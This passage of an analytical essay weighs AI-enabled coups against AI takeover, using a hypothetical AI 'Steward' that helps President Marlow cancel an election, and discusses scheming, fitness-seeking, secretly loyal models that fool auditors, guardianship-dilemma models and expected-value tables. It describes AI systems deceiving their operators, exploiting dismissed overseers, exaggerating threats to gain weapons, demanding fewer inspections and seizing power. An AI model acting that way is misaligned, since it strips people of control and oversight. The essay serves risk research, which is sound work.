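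Suppose instead that Steward has mild unintended goals. It mostly wants to do as Marlow says, but training has also left it attached to the agencies it runs. It helps with the coup, and Marlow comes to rule the country. But it resists him more than he realises, drafting budgets slightly larger than he would like and taking a long time to close an office he wants shut. Steward is content with its job, would gain little from more power, and dislikes some of what it would have to do to get it. In Carlsmith's framework, all three count against going rogue.

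The dismissals change that calculation, though, because they removed the people who could have stopped Steward. Carlsmith points out that much of the classic argument for AI takeover assumes an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for being in charge may be enough. Marlow has moved Steward closer to that position. A system that would never have started a coup by itself might overrule him once doing so had almost no downside. He is safer if its unintended goals concern only the near future, because then it has less use for lasting power.

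Partly successful alignment could also turn out worse for Marlow. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) raises the possibility that developers give an AI some of the values they wanted but fail to make it averse to seizing power to pursue them. A Steward like this might help Marlow cancel the handover and then remove him because it believed that would serve the public good.

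Finally, suppose Steward is scheming. It has had a long-term goal all along, its copies share that goal, and it obeyed Marlow for three years because obedience brought it more responsibility. It has a strong reason to help him and may have suggested the dismissals itself. Now nobody in the government can overrule it. It could push him aside that afternoon or let him go on signing decrees. Marlow could not tell from its behaviour that it was scheming, because a Steward that wanted only good ratings would have served him just as faithfully until now.

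The weight to give Marlow's survival depends on which kind of misalignment is most common. Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking more likely than scheming and says that misalignment in real systems has recently been shifting toward it. Redwood also calls its analysis speculative, and today's systems may be a poor guide to systems that could overthrow a government. But if Redwood is right, a failure of alignment could quite easily leave a person in charge for some time.

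### Would the AI keep its human partner?

Finnveden suggested that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, partly because an AI that gave power back to the person who had ordered the coup would appear to be aligned. Another participant in the discussion doubted this. If a misaligned AI had found it convenient to use humans to take over the United States, it would probably still find them useful immediately afterwards, and it might keep them until it had gathered more power.

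Finnveden accepted that this could happen, and suggested that a figurehead might help the AI in international politics, because foreign governments might unite against an AI that had openly overthrown a president.

If so, the leader's usefulness would depend partly on how strong those foreign governments were. Finnveden expected AI to be very capable by the time it could carry out a coup. If its country also had a big lead over others, the new regime could probably soon end the international race as well, and a leader who had seized power at home might be willing to try abroad. With such a lead, the AI would not need the leader for long, but in a close race it might need him or her for years. Finnveden conceded that his argument about ending the race would not work in a close race.

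The leader could also be useful to the AI at home, because some officials might accept orders from him that they would refuse from a machine. But this matters less with each official he replaces with AI, so replacing them may make him feel more secure while shortening the time he remains useful.

### What "human takeover" means when the leader is a figurehead

If the scheming Steward lets Marlow stay in office, Marlow is a figurehead. Finnveden left open whether to call such a case a human takeover or an AI takeover, even when the AIs are almost guaranteed to eventually take control.

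*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) describes AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Marlow's citizens lost power when he cancelled the handover, but that was a human's decision. Steward gained power at the same moment, since nobody can now overrule it, but it has not yet used that power against him. The definition therefore doesn't immediately settle whether the AI takeover has already happened or will happen on the day Steward first refuses an order.

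Marlow gives the orders, but that doesn't show that Marlow rules, since a puppet king gives orders too. We learn more by looking at whose wishes shape events, but this can't tell us who rules when two parties want the same thing for now, as Marlow and Steward did when they both wanted the auditors gone.

A better test is what would happen if they disagreed about something that mattered to both of them. If Steward would get its way, Steward already holds the power, even if no such disagreement occurs in Marlow's lifetime. This test seems close to what people usually mean by being in charge. By this test, a leader who mistakenly believes he is in charge has not achieved a human takeover, even if everyone else believes it too.

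The test's result depends on facts about Steward's goals and abilities that nobody could check at the time and that may change. A Steward that wanted only high ratings might begin as his instrument and later become capable enough to win any dispute over who controls them.

Finnveden pointed out that the chance of AI eventually holding power is the same whatever we call the period before it does. But Marlow's prisoners are in prison on his orders, and Steward's ability to overrule him does little to help them. That is good reason for someone worried about the next ten years to treat this as a human power grab. A forecast of who will hold power in a century should not count it as a case of humans keeping control.

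### Plotting can raise the risk even if the coup fails

A person who wants to seize power may weaken the protections against misaligned AI long before he acts. Those protections may stay weakened even if he then backs out or loses to a rival.

To give an AI a secret loyalty, the plotter might have to train it to reason about hiding its loyalties from everyone else and deceiving its auditors, which are skills that a scheming AI needs. The participant who described "divide and rule" gave this as one way that human power-seeking would greatly increase the danger from AI. If the police arrest the plotter, his systems may still be running in government offices, and investigators will have to question them to work out whom or what they serve, even though he trained them to deceive investigators.

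He will probably also be in a hurry because, as the same participant argued, winning the race could bring him personal dominance. Hurried developers may simply train an AI until they no longer see it misbehave. Redwood Research warns that doing this repeatedly tends to favour more patient and ambitious kinds of misalignment. For example, training might replace an AI that openly grabs rewards with one that waits until nobody can stop it.

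The people who would object to a coup are often the same people who would object to an unsafe deployment, so a leader who dismisses them removes both kinds of objection. Redwood Research expects many fitness-seekers to misbehave noticeably at first, which would give their developers a chance to slow down. That chance does little good if the remaining staff have learned not to give the leader bad news.

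The plotter also has reasons to weaken safeguards directly. He might rush AI from a single company into the military, or deploy it widely without proper checks. He might follow an AI adviser's plan that he doesn't fully understand and nobody independent has examined. These actions would give a misaligned AI access and trust that it would otherwise have to obtain for itself.

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has measured how much human power-seeking adds to the risk of AI takeover. A plotter who took the danger of betrayal seriously might also secure his AI systems more strictly than a careless but law-abiding company would, though he would still have to make exceptions for his own plans.

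### Is this just AI takeover under another name?

Someone who expects alignment to fail could accept the whole story and still deny that human power grabs are a separate problem. On this view, Marlow is a detail in how Steward took over, and people should focus on Steward.

If Steward is scheming, this may be a fair description of how things end, but it leaves out why they happened. Without Marlow, Steward would have had to get past its auditors, keep the engineers from retraining it and deal with the officers who could overrule it, and any of them might have discovered what it was doing. If Steward could have managed all this easily, Marlow only made the takeover happen sooner, and stopping him would have gained little. But if Steward was not yet strong enough to act alone, his ambition helped cause the takeover, and stopping him would have prevented or at least delayed it.

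The objection is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that needs no human help, and much weaker for systems that can take over a country only with a human partner. Such systems may well come first.

If Steward wants only good ratings or slightly larger budgets, the objection is also wrong about who ends up in power, because Marlow can be truly in charge, at least for a time. Solving alignment would not have prevented his coup, since an aligned Steward would have served him better.

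Marlow's rule may still not last. Redwood Research expects even fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk of escaping human control once they are far more capable than humans, which is largely MIRI's view too. An AI adviser whose work Marlow can no longer check may tell him to build such a system.

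## Whether the risk of betrayal would deter a would-be ruler

President Marlow dismissed everyone who could overrule Steward because he never imagined that Steward might turn on him. A more careful plotter would consider that risk, and it might deter him. If most plotters reasoned this way, the difficulty of alignment would protect people from human power grabs, because plotters would be too afraid of their own AI to attempt one. Filan raised this hope, which he called his "hopium", with Davidson in their August 2025 interview.

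### An AI that lies on your behalf

Filan was thinking of the head of an AI company, who would probably have to keep the AI's loyalty to him secret. Secret loyalty looks much like scheming, so an executive who managed to create it would know that his AI could hide its loyalties, and he ought to wonder whether it was hiding some from him. If it was, the AI might end up with any power he used it to seize.

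Davidson was not convinced. He said that an AI may be able to deceive its makers without being inclined to, and that an executive might have good evidence about its inclinations. For example, the executive's researchers might have studied the model's inner workings throughout training and found no sign that it had goals of its own.

An AI's secret loyalty might not even be evidence that it could fool the company. Engineers could have trained it to pass the tests that outside auditors use, and passing those would be little evidence that it could pass harder tests it hadn't seen. The company could keep its best tests for scheming out of the training. If the AI couldn't cheat on those, the company would have no reason to be alarmed that it had fooled the auditors.

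For similar reasons, Davidson strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does. A scheming AI has to work out by itself, without practice, what situation it is in, how to pass every test and when to act. A plotter could have a million very capable AIs solve these problems, then train the solutions into the system. Simple secret loyalties that evade some audits already exist, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), detection stayed low overall even when auditors knew whom the model served.

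But the million researchers in Davidson's example are AIs too. If they have goals of their own, they have as much time to plan a deception as the plotter does, and he may rely on them to design his tests. The blog post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* points out that a secret loyalty has to resist later attempts to train it out. If the researchers build in a loyalty to something else, he may be unable to train that out either.

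Davidson's reply also depends on how good the company's tests are. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI is scheming, and it passes a test that an honest system always passes. The pass lowers that chance to about 0.5% if the test detects a scheming system nine times in ten, but only to about 4.5% if it does so one time in ten. To find out how often the test works, he would need to try it on systems he already knew were scheming, and systems he trained to scheme might behave differently from one that started scheming on its own.

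If alignment is very hard, the executive's tests are probably of the worse kind, so Filan is right about how worried the executive should be. But the executive may not be that worried, because he may sincerely believe that his tests are of the better kind.

### One chance in twenty

Filan then asked Davidson to suppose that the executive is 95% confident in the AI. A coup would then carry a 5% chance of hastening "AI doom", and the heads of AI companies already seem, from the outside, to have comfortable lives. Filan thought this should deter them unless they were extremely confident.

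Davidson replied that the company may be about to deploy the AI anyway. Its leaders may put the risk of misalignment at 5% or 0.5%, but they have decided to accept it. Adding a secret loyalty would teach the AI more ways to deceive people, which Davidson agreed was scary, but he saw no reason why it would make an aligned AI misaligned.

Filan pointed out that besides making the AI loyal to him, the executive has to spread it more widely and give it more ability to gain power than he otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he hadn't considered. Someone planning a coup would want to get his AI into the world faster than his competitors, since he could be much less sure of winning if another company's AI controlled half the military. So an executive who kept his AI out of the military because he feared misalignment would have the same reason not to use it for a coup.

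Davidson found this only slightly reassuring, because he expects AI companies to deploy their systems widely without worrying enough about misalignment. Filan conceded that if a plotter would deploy only 20% more AI than he had already planned, the increase probably wouldn't stop him.

Invented numbers can illustrate this disagreement. Suppose the executive values ruling at 1, an AI takeover at 0, and his present life at *u*, somewhere in between. If *u* is 0.9, he would attempt a coup only if he had at least a 90% chance of ruling and at most a 10% chance of an AI takeover. This ignores, for now, the possibility that other people defeat the coup.

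Suppose first that AI poses no danger to him if he does nothing, and that a coup carries a 5% risk of betrayal. The coup is worth 0.95 to him, so he holds back only if *u* is above 0.95.

Now suppose his company will deploy the AI whatever he does, and the AI has a 5% chance of taking over. Doing nothing is then worth only 0.95 × *u*, because he keeps his present life only if the AI doesn't take over. If a coup would raise the risk to 8%, the coup is worth 0.92, so he holds back only if *u* is above 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. The risk therefore deters fewer people than before, even though the total is higher.

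In general, if the chance of an AI takeover is *p* without the coup and *q* with it, the danger deters him only when *u* is above (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of AI takeover if he does nothing | Chance if he attempts a coup | He holds back if *u* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.97 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.74 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 10% | (nothing deters him) |

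The 30% row is closer to what Finnveden's argument about dismissed overseers implies. A plotter who accepted that argument would have much more to fear than one who accepted Davidson's.

The two rows with risks of about 90% show that even MIRI's level of pessimism may not deter a plotter. If he can avoid the danger by leaving AI alone, almost any tolerable life is better than a coup. But if he thinks somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, he will expect nearly the same danger with or without a coup, and may decide he might as well try to rule.

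In the last row, he thinks he would handle AI more safely than the people now in charge, perhaps because he would stop a reckless race. The danger of AI takeover then gives him a reason to attempt the coup. So someone who worries a great deal about alignment and trusts himself with absolute power can be more dangerous than someone who has never thought about alignment.

Two of the simplifications matter. One is leaving out the chance that people defeat the coup. If that chance is 50% and prison is also worth 0, the threshold in the 5%-to-8% case drops from 0.97 to about 0.48. Without any extra risk from AI it would be 0.50, so nearly all of the deterrence comes from ordinary opposition.

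The other is that an AI takeover could kill everyone, and the executive may care about other people too. If he rates a takeover at −9 instead of 0, the threshold in the 5%-to-8% case falls from 0.97 to about 0.68. But people who care that much about others are probably not the most likely to attempt a coup.

### The danger has to be visible

These percentages are the plotter's own estimates. If the true risk of betrayal is 60% and he believes it is 2%, he will act as though it were 2%.

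Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to put it in charge of a robot army, but one who wrongly trusted it might well do so. As he understands it, people who worry about misalignment mostly have this kind of mistaken trust in mind.

Solving alignment therefore makes coups more likely mainly if everyone would otherwise have known that it was unsolved. If people would have trusted the AI anyway, the risk of betrayal wasn't deterring anyone, so solving alignment only changes who holds power after the coup.

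Hard alignment therefore deters plotters best when AI fails early and openly. Otherwise they see a long record of good behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments, companies and society complacent. The paper also notes that even a truly aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. So an AI that a plotter correctly judges to be aligned may no longer be aligned by the time he needs it.

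### Who would go ahead

Even if most people who could attempt a coup were afraid of their AI, whoever went ahead would probably be atypical. The winner of an auction for something of uncertain value is often the bidder who overestimated its value most. Similarly, a person who attempts a coup with AI is likely to have underestimated the risk of betrayal, or to have unusually little to lose.

Suppose that ten people are in a position to try to seize power, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the AI is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them is wrong. That person would also have to want to rule, but wanting to rule may make someone less careful about the evidence.

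Competition could make this worse. An executive who takes misalignment seriously may delay a release to run more tests while a less worried competitor pulls ahead. By the time AI is strong enough for a coup, the people with the strongest systems may be those who worried least.

Their mistakes would not be fully independent, though. If an AI system publicly turned on its operators, all ten people would hear about it, and most of them would probably become more cautious. An alarming result that one company kept to itself would frighten only the people who saw it.

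Davidson allows for some deterrence in his forecast. He told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, a number he called "very made up", and he gave about the same figure for AI takeover. He did not put the chance of a coup higher partly because a plotter would have to be really confident that the AI wasn't secretly misaligned.

### Company heads and heads of state

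The fear of betrayal would probably deter the head of an AI company more than a head of state. The executive employs people who study misalignment and can tell him about it. He is also likely to have a comfortable life to lose, and he would have to act in secret, which adds another danger.

Even once secret loyalties are easier to install, an executive might not know how well he had hidden one. Someone could keep a copy of the model and use a better test to discover the loyalty five years later. The training data leaves records, and his own employees might investigate. Davidson thinks a plotter might remain unsure whether he would be caught until quite late in AI's development.

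The executive also has to make the army's AI systems loyal to him. Since Davidson doesn't expect a general-purpose model to control every drone and robot directly, the model would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that all ultimately answered to one small group, while military contractors, who already worry about foreign spies, checked the designs. This might be impossible. If the executive managed it, he would be relying on the AI's honesty in many places that he could not inspect himself.

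A president can do most of this openly, on his authority as commander-in-chief, so there is little for anyone to expose. He also doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, since the plan is obvious once the robots obey him. He may therefore be able to use weaker AI, which is less likely to be capable of betraying him.

A would-be ruler may never face the single decision that the table describes. In Davidson's account, a president with loyal robots ignores one limit on his power, then another, and sends the robots to break up a protest when human soldiers might have refused. He trusts the robots more each time they obey, though he learns as little from their obedience as Marlow did from Steward's.

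His information about alignment will probably come second-hand, from companies that want to sell to him and officials who want to keep their jobs. He may also have less to lose than the executive. For a president who expects to leave office soon and perhaps face prosecution, *u* could be quite low.

Davidson sees considerations on both sides about whether a company head or a president is more likely to attempt a coup. The company head has exclusive access to the best AI by default, while a president would have to intervene to get it. But if only the risk of betrayal is holding them back, the president looks harder to deter.

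### Rulers who armed their guards

Rulers faced a similar choice long before AI. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is usually strong enough to overthrow her. Machiavelli warned princes that they could not trust a capable mercenary captain and that an incapable one would ruin them. A few countries, such as Costa Rica, have avoided the problem by having no army. Most rulers have taken the risk, although coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

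Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the traditional account, which draws on Samuel Huntington and Peter Feaver among others, a ruler who faces a greater threat needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. Timothy Besley and James Robinson argued that rulers who cannot credibly promise to pay their soldiers enough will keep the army small. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin suggested that a ruler may prefer a less competent deputy, because a competent one can tell when the enemy is weak and he would gain from betrayal.

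*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits her enemies, which the traditional account overlooks. If those enemies are strong, he may seize power and then lose the country to them, so a serious threat can keep him loyal.

In their mathematical model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then decides whether to stage a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards faces the enemy. A force of strength *s* beats an opponent of strength *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving a surviving ruler is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

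(chance of beating the enemy) × (chance of winning the coup − *b*) ≤ *c*.

McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30 in their charts. Suppose the army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's guards have a strength of 1, so that a coup would succeed 80% of the time. Against an enemy of strength 1, the army would also win 80% of the time. The coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general and loyalty 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, so he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 4, the army would win only 50% of the time. The coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal.

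In this model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup, by keeping the army weak if necessary. A coup becomes possible when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she is fairly sure that the threat is small, she keeps the army small. If she thinks it is probably large, she arms the general heavily, knowing that he will rebel if the threat turns out to be small. A rational ruler may therefore accept a real chance of betrayal because she also has to survive other enemies.

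This result comes from a deliberately simple model, and the evidence for it is indirect. Coups are less common during wars and international crises, which fits the theory but has other possible explanations. McMahon and Slantchev also found that of Saddam Hussein's 27 most senior commanders at the end of the Iran–Iraq War, 19 kept their posts or were promoted over the next few years. This suggests that he wanted capable generals even after the danger had passed. People who use AI to rule will probably want the most capable AI too.

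### How far AI resembles a palace guard

The model's explanation of betrayal fits AI well. The general is dangerous when he knows something the ruler doesn't, and an AI might know far more than any general about her enemies and its own abilities and goals. If she relies on it for intelligence reports, it could exaggerate a foreign threat so that she gives it more weapons.

Foreign enemies might also keep a misaligned AI loyal for a while, for much the same reason that Finnveden thinks such an AI might keep a figurehead. But in the model this protection weakens as the army gets stronger. With the same values of *b* and *c*, an army a hundred times as strong as the ruler's guards stays loyal only if the enemy is about 147 times as strong as the guards, and so stronger than the army. A plotter whose coup depends on exclusive access to the best AI hopes that no such enemy exists, but without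 one the AI has one less reason to stay loyal.

A would-be ruler who relies on AI has fewer ways to manage the danger of betrayal than an ordinary ruler does. The ruler in the model knows what her general gains from serving her, can pick one from a privileged group, and can limit his army. With a misaligned AI, there may be nobody who knows what it wants, so it is hard to give it a reason to stay loyal, unless it wants something as simple as good ratings. The would-be ruler also can't keep his AI weak if he needs it to overpower a state.

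Another traditional precaution is to set one armed force against another. Erica De Bruin's research, discussed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, indicates that coups succeed less often against rulers who have presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. This helps partly because the forces' commanders have different interests. Copies of a single AI may all have the same goals, in which case dividing them into two forces would achieve little. A plotter could use AI from two companies, but both would have to be willing to help him.

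Guards can also fail a ruler without attacking him. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. An AI that runs the ministries might be just as useful to the next government. If it expects that government to keep using it, it may do nothing to stop an uprising.

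An army can also exploit a dictator's dependence on it to make demands of him, as Svolik (2013) argues in *Contracting on Violence*. His data suggest that soldiers are most likely to intervene in politics when the threat of mass opposition is moderate. An AI might similarly ask for more computing power or fewer inspections. Many rulers have tolerated demanding armies, and a plotter might accept such terms from an AI without realising how much he was giving away.

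AI may even seem to solve the guardianship dilemma for someone who already rules. Davidson thinks that China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-enabled executive coup because their leaders start with so much power. Such a leader already depends on officers who could depose him. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that they will and a 5% chance that AI will betray him, he has a reason to replace them with machines as soon as he can. But he has known officers all his life and can draw on a long history of coups to judge their loyalty, while his only evidence about AI is the good behaviour of systems that have never had the chance to overthrow him.

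## What preventing a human power grab is worth as alignment gets harder

If some plotters will try to seize power whatever the danger, everyone else has to decide how much stopping them is worth. Someone who expects alignment to fail may doubt that stopping them is worth anything. A dictator who took power in time might even prevent an AI takeover that would have killed everyone.

When Davidson introduced the coups report online in 2025, he argued that work against AI-enabled coups would be valuable even if a successful human power grab were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do this work. One more person can achieve a lot on a problem that hardly anyone works on, even if a more crowded problem is worse. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours mentions a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations. As of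 September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants, for $4 million.

### The argument that a dictator would be the lesser evil

A critic replied that the one-tenth figure might support the opposite conclusion, because a human takeover could be very good news if it ended the race that produces most of the risk of AI takeover.

Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's potential value, and an AI takeover nearly all of it. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 30% expects to lose about 30% of that value. A dictatorship that ruled out AI takeover would lose only 10%, so it would be an improvement. The same is true for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%, as many people who study AI risk do.

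This calculation assumes that a dictator is as likely to replace a bad future as a good one, an assumption Finnveden rejected. He agreed that less risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race within that country. But a successful coup would also suggest that alignment was going well, because an AI able to take over a country would have handed power to the person who told it to do so. In that case, an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

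An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there are a hundred coup attempts, all with AI strong enough to overthrow the government. In fifty of them, the AI is aligned with the plotter and hands him power. In the other fifty, it is misaligned and lets him rule in only ten of those. Suppose also that without a coup attempt, the aligned AI would never have taken over, and the misaligned AI would have done so 80% of the time.

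Without the coup attempts, AI would have taken over in forty of the hundred cases. Sixty of the attempts end with a human ruler, but only eight of those sixty (about 13%) would otherwise have ended in AI takeover. In the other fifty-two, nobody would have taken over. The remaining forty attempts end in AI takeover, including eight cases where it would not have happened otherwise. So the attempts prevent eight AI takeovers, cause eight others, and produce sixty dictatorships.

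Another participant found Finnveden's evidence weak because a misaligned AI might keep its human partner for a while. They also expected reckless competition between countries to continue after a coup and doubted that many plotters would be trying to stop the race.

The participant thought that the possibility of a coup in the United States would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean the country had failed to rule out something almost nobody wants, and had probably failed at basic alignment work too. There are practical ways to make a coup harder, such as better security at AI companies and audits of their models, and some of these would also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

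Both inferences can be sound. The possibility of a coup is a bad sign about alignment, but the AI letting the plotter rule afterward is a good sign. That good sign is weak on the day of the coup and gets stronger the longer he rules, especially once the AI no longer needs him.

### Putting numbers on one attempt

Nobody in that discussion wrote down a formula. The one below, which uses invented inputs, helps to locate the disagreement.

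Suppose an AI takeover counts as a loss of 1, a lasting human takeover as a loss of *h*, and a future with neither as a loss of 0. Suppose also that someone attempts a power grab that will overthrow the government unless it is stopped. Let *s* be the chance that, if nobody stops it, the AI leaves that person in power for good. Let *a* be the chance of an AI takeover if somebody does stop it.

If the attempt goes ahead, the expected loss is *s* × *h* from dictatorship plus (1 − *s*) from AI takeover. If somebody stops it, the expected loss is *a*. Stopping it is therefore worth

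*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) − *a*.

A figurehead whom the AI later overrules counts as an AI takeover here, however long he stays in office.

| Case | *s* | *a* | Value of stopping the attempt if *h* = 0.1 | Value if *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Alignment hard | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Alignment nearly hopeless | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| The critic's case | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.05 |

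With *h* at 0.1, stopping a coup is worth 0.22 when alignment is hard, compared with 0.10 when it is solved. The 0.10 comes entirely from preventing a dictatorship, which accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.22. The other 0.20 comes from lowering the chance of an AI takeover. This assumes that the coup attempt would raise that chance from 60% to 80% by removing the AI's overseers. If the chance were 80% with or without the attempt, stopping the coup would be worth only 0.02.

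If alignment is so hard that AI takes over 95% of the time whether or not anyone prevents a human coup, preventing one can improve the outcome in at most 5% of cases. MIRI's researchers expect odds close to these if governments do not act. People who share that expectation can treat power grabs as a minor problem without contradicting themselves, even if they think dictatorship is half as bad as AI takeover.

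In the critic's case, stopping the coup does a lot of harm because it raises the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 50%. Finnveden replies, in effect, that these two probabilities rarely occur together. If an AI has a 90% chance of serving a plotter faithfully after he has dismissed everyone who could restrain it, it is probably well aligned with its operators, and so is unlikely to have a 50% chance of taking over a country that still has its auditors and engineers. If *s* is 0.9 and *a* is only 0.05, stopping the coup is worth 0.14.

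To show that stopping a coup does harm, the critic would have to prove that the dictator would have made AI takeover less likely. If a coup does not make takeover less likely, then 1 − *s* is at least *a*, and by the formula, stopping the coup is worth at least *s* × *h*, which cannot be negative.

If alignment works for today's systems but fails for much stronger ones, a plotter could seize power with obedient AI and then forbid anyone to build anything better. His AI's loyalty would be weak evidence that the superintelligence his country would otherwise have built would also have been loyal. Finnveden's inference is weakest in this case, because it relies on the AI that carries out the coup being a good guide to the AI that would have taken over without one.

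Even so, *s* reaches 0.9 only if the ruler keeps his ban permanently, whatever his foreign rivals build. With *h* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.5, stopping him is worthwhile if *s* is below about 0.56.

The critic's case also depends much more on *h* than the hard case does. Raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a large harm into a small benefit in the critic's case, but only raises the value from 0.22 to 0.30 in the hard case. In the hard case, the AI is unlikely to leave the plotter in power, so how badly he would rule makes little difference.

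The formula gives only the value of stopping one attempt that would otherwise succeed. The total value of preventing power grabs also depends on how many people try, and the fear of betrayal may reduce that number. The formula leaves out the damage from failed attempts and, if the AI removes a ruler after ten years, the harm to the people he imprisoned in the meantime. It also counts no harm after a foiled coup unless AI takes over, although another plotter might succeed the following year.

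It also assumes that whatever stops the coup doesn't otherwise change the chance of AI takeover. Finnveden thought that anyone who accepts the one-tenth figure should check this assumption for each protective measure, since some measures could make AI takeover more likely.

### Would an AI rule worse than a person?

The one-tenth figure was a concession for the sake of argument. In a rough research note for Forethought, published in January 2025 and updated that May, Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. That would make *h* greater than 1. Stopping a coup could then never do harm in the formula, because even a coup in which the AI stayed loyal would be worse than an AI takeover.

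Davidson points out that evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that people still often gain from bad behaviour nobody sees. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thinks current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people, and that future ones will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

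But an AI or person that seizes power is not typical. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but much less about what future AI systems will value. AIs could therefore have better values than people on average, even if an AI that seized power would have worse values than a person who did.

For example, suppose moral scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. Suppose also that any person or AI system scoring below −1 will seize power if they can. The people who seize power then average about −1.5, and the AI systems that do so average about −2.8.

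Davidson argues that this picture is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want the world to be like. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be more self-obsessed, manipulative and callous than average. Some may be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A secure world ruler would have less reason to hurt people than a politician still competing for power, but might do it anyway. Davidson also expects an AI that could take over the world to be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them too by taking his AI's advice.

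The note also contains an argument against its own conclusion. Developers are running out of human writing to train on, so future systems may learn mainly from automated tasks that are scored automatically, such as programming. This could give them a drive to make progress every minute, or a dislike of clocks that show they are behind schedule. If an AI with drives like these ruled the world, it might fill it with efficient projects that have no value to anyone.

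### Hard alignment could also make AI takeover worse

Commenters on the Forethought note pressed this last point. One of them, evhub, thought Davidson's reasoning was correct if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The reasoning might hold if developers kept training AI mostly to predict human writing, with a little extra training to behave well. But evhub expected them to rely more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and thought systems trained this way would be much harder to align.

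Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely an AI takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad a takeover would be. The reply was that it affects both, because the harder it is to give an AI the values its developers want, the more likely the AI is to have values that lead it to seize power, and the worse those values are likely to be.

If so, *h* varies. It compares a human takeover with an AI takeover, so it falls as AI takeovers get worse, even if human takeovers stay equally bad. Someone might reasonably set *h* at 0.5 for a world where alignment nearly works and 0.1 for one where it fails badly.

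Other commenters disagreed about whether an AI's values would be recognisable. Davidson expects AI to care about things that people can understand, because people and AI systems divide the world into similar concepts. One commenter objected that networks trained by trial and error routinely learn goals very different from the ones their trainers wanted. Someone replied that an AI's goal can be wrong but still understandable. The objector agreed and said they had no strong evidence that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to understand.

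The same commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human power grab to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another participant was not reassured, because nobody has ever had enough power to do without other people. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed its cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

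The first commenter thought even this would be very different from extinction, because a world with surviving people might one day recover. He also thought a dictator would have a reason to keep some people alive, because most of what people want once they are fed and safe involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. The other participant replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so a dictator might not miss human company.

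One participant pointed out that the right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails, because extra work could change those. An AI that is only just misaligned probably keeps some human values, which brings *h* closer to 1 for people working on alignment when it is nearly solved. This offers little reassurance to people who think it is far from solved.

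The thread did not settle the matter. A former researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, recalled that the question had often come up there. By this commenter's account, several people had concluded that human takeover was probably better, and Davidson's own arguments seemed to support that conclusion. These arguments are about minds that don't exist yet, and nobody has measured anything that would fix a value for *h*.

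### Would absolute power make a ruler kinder?

In 2026, two writers debated online what would happen if one person or a handful controlled a superintelligence that obeyed orders, and whether giving many people such AI would be safer. They exchanged and revised their statements for about a month before publishing them. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, or that developers give it good values of its own instead of making it obey.

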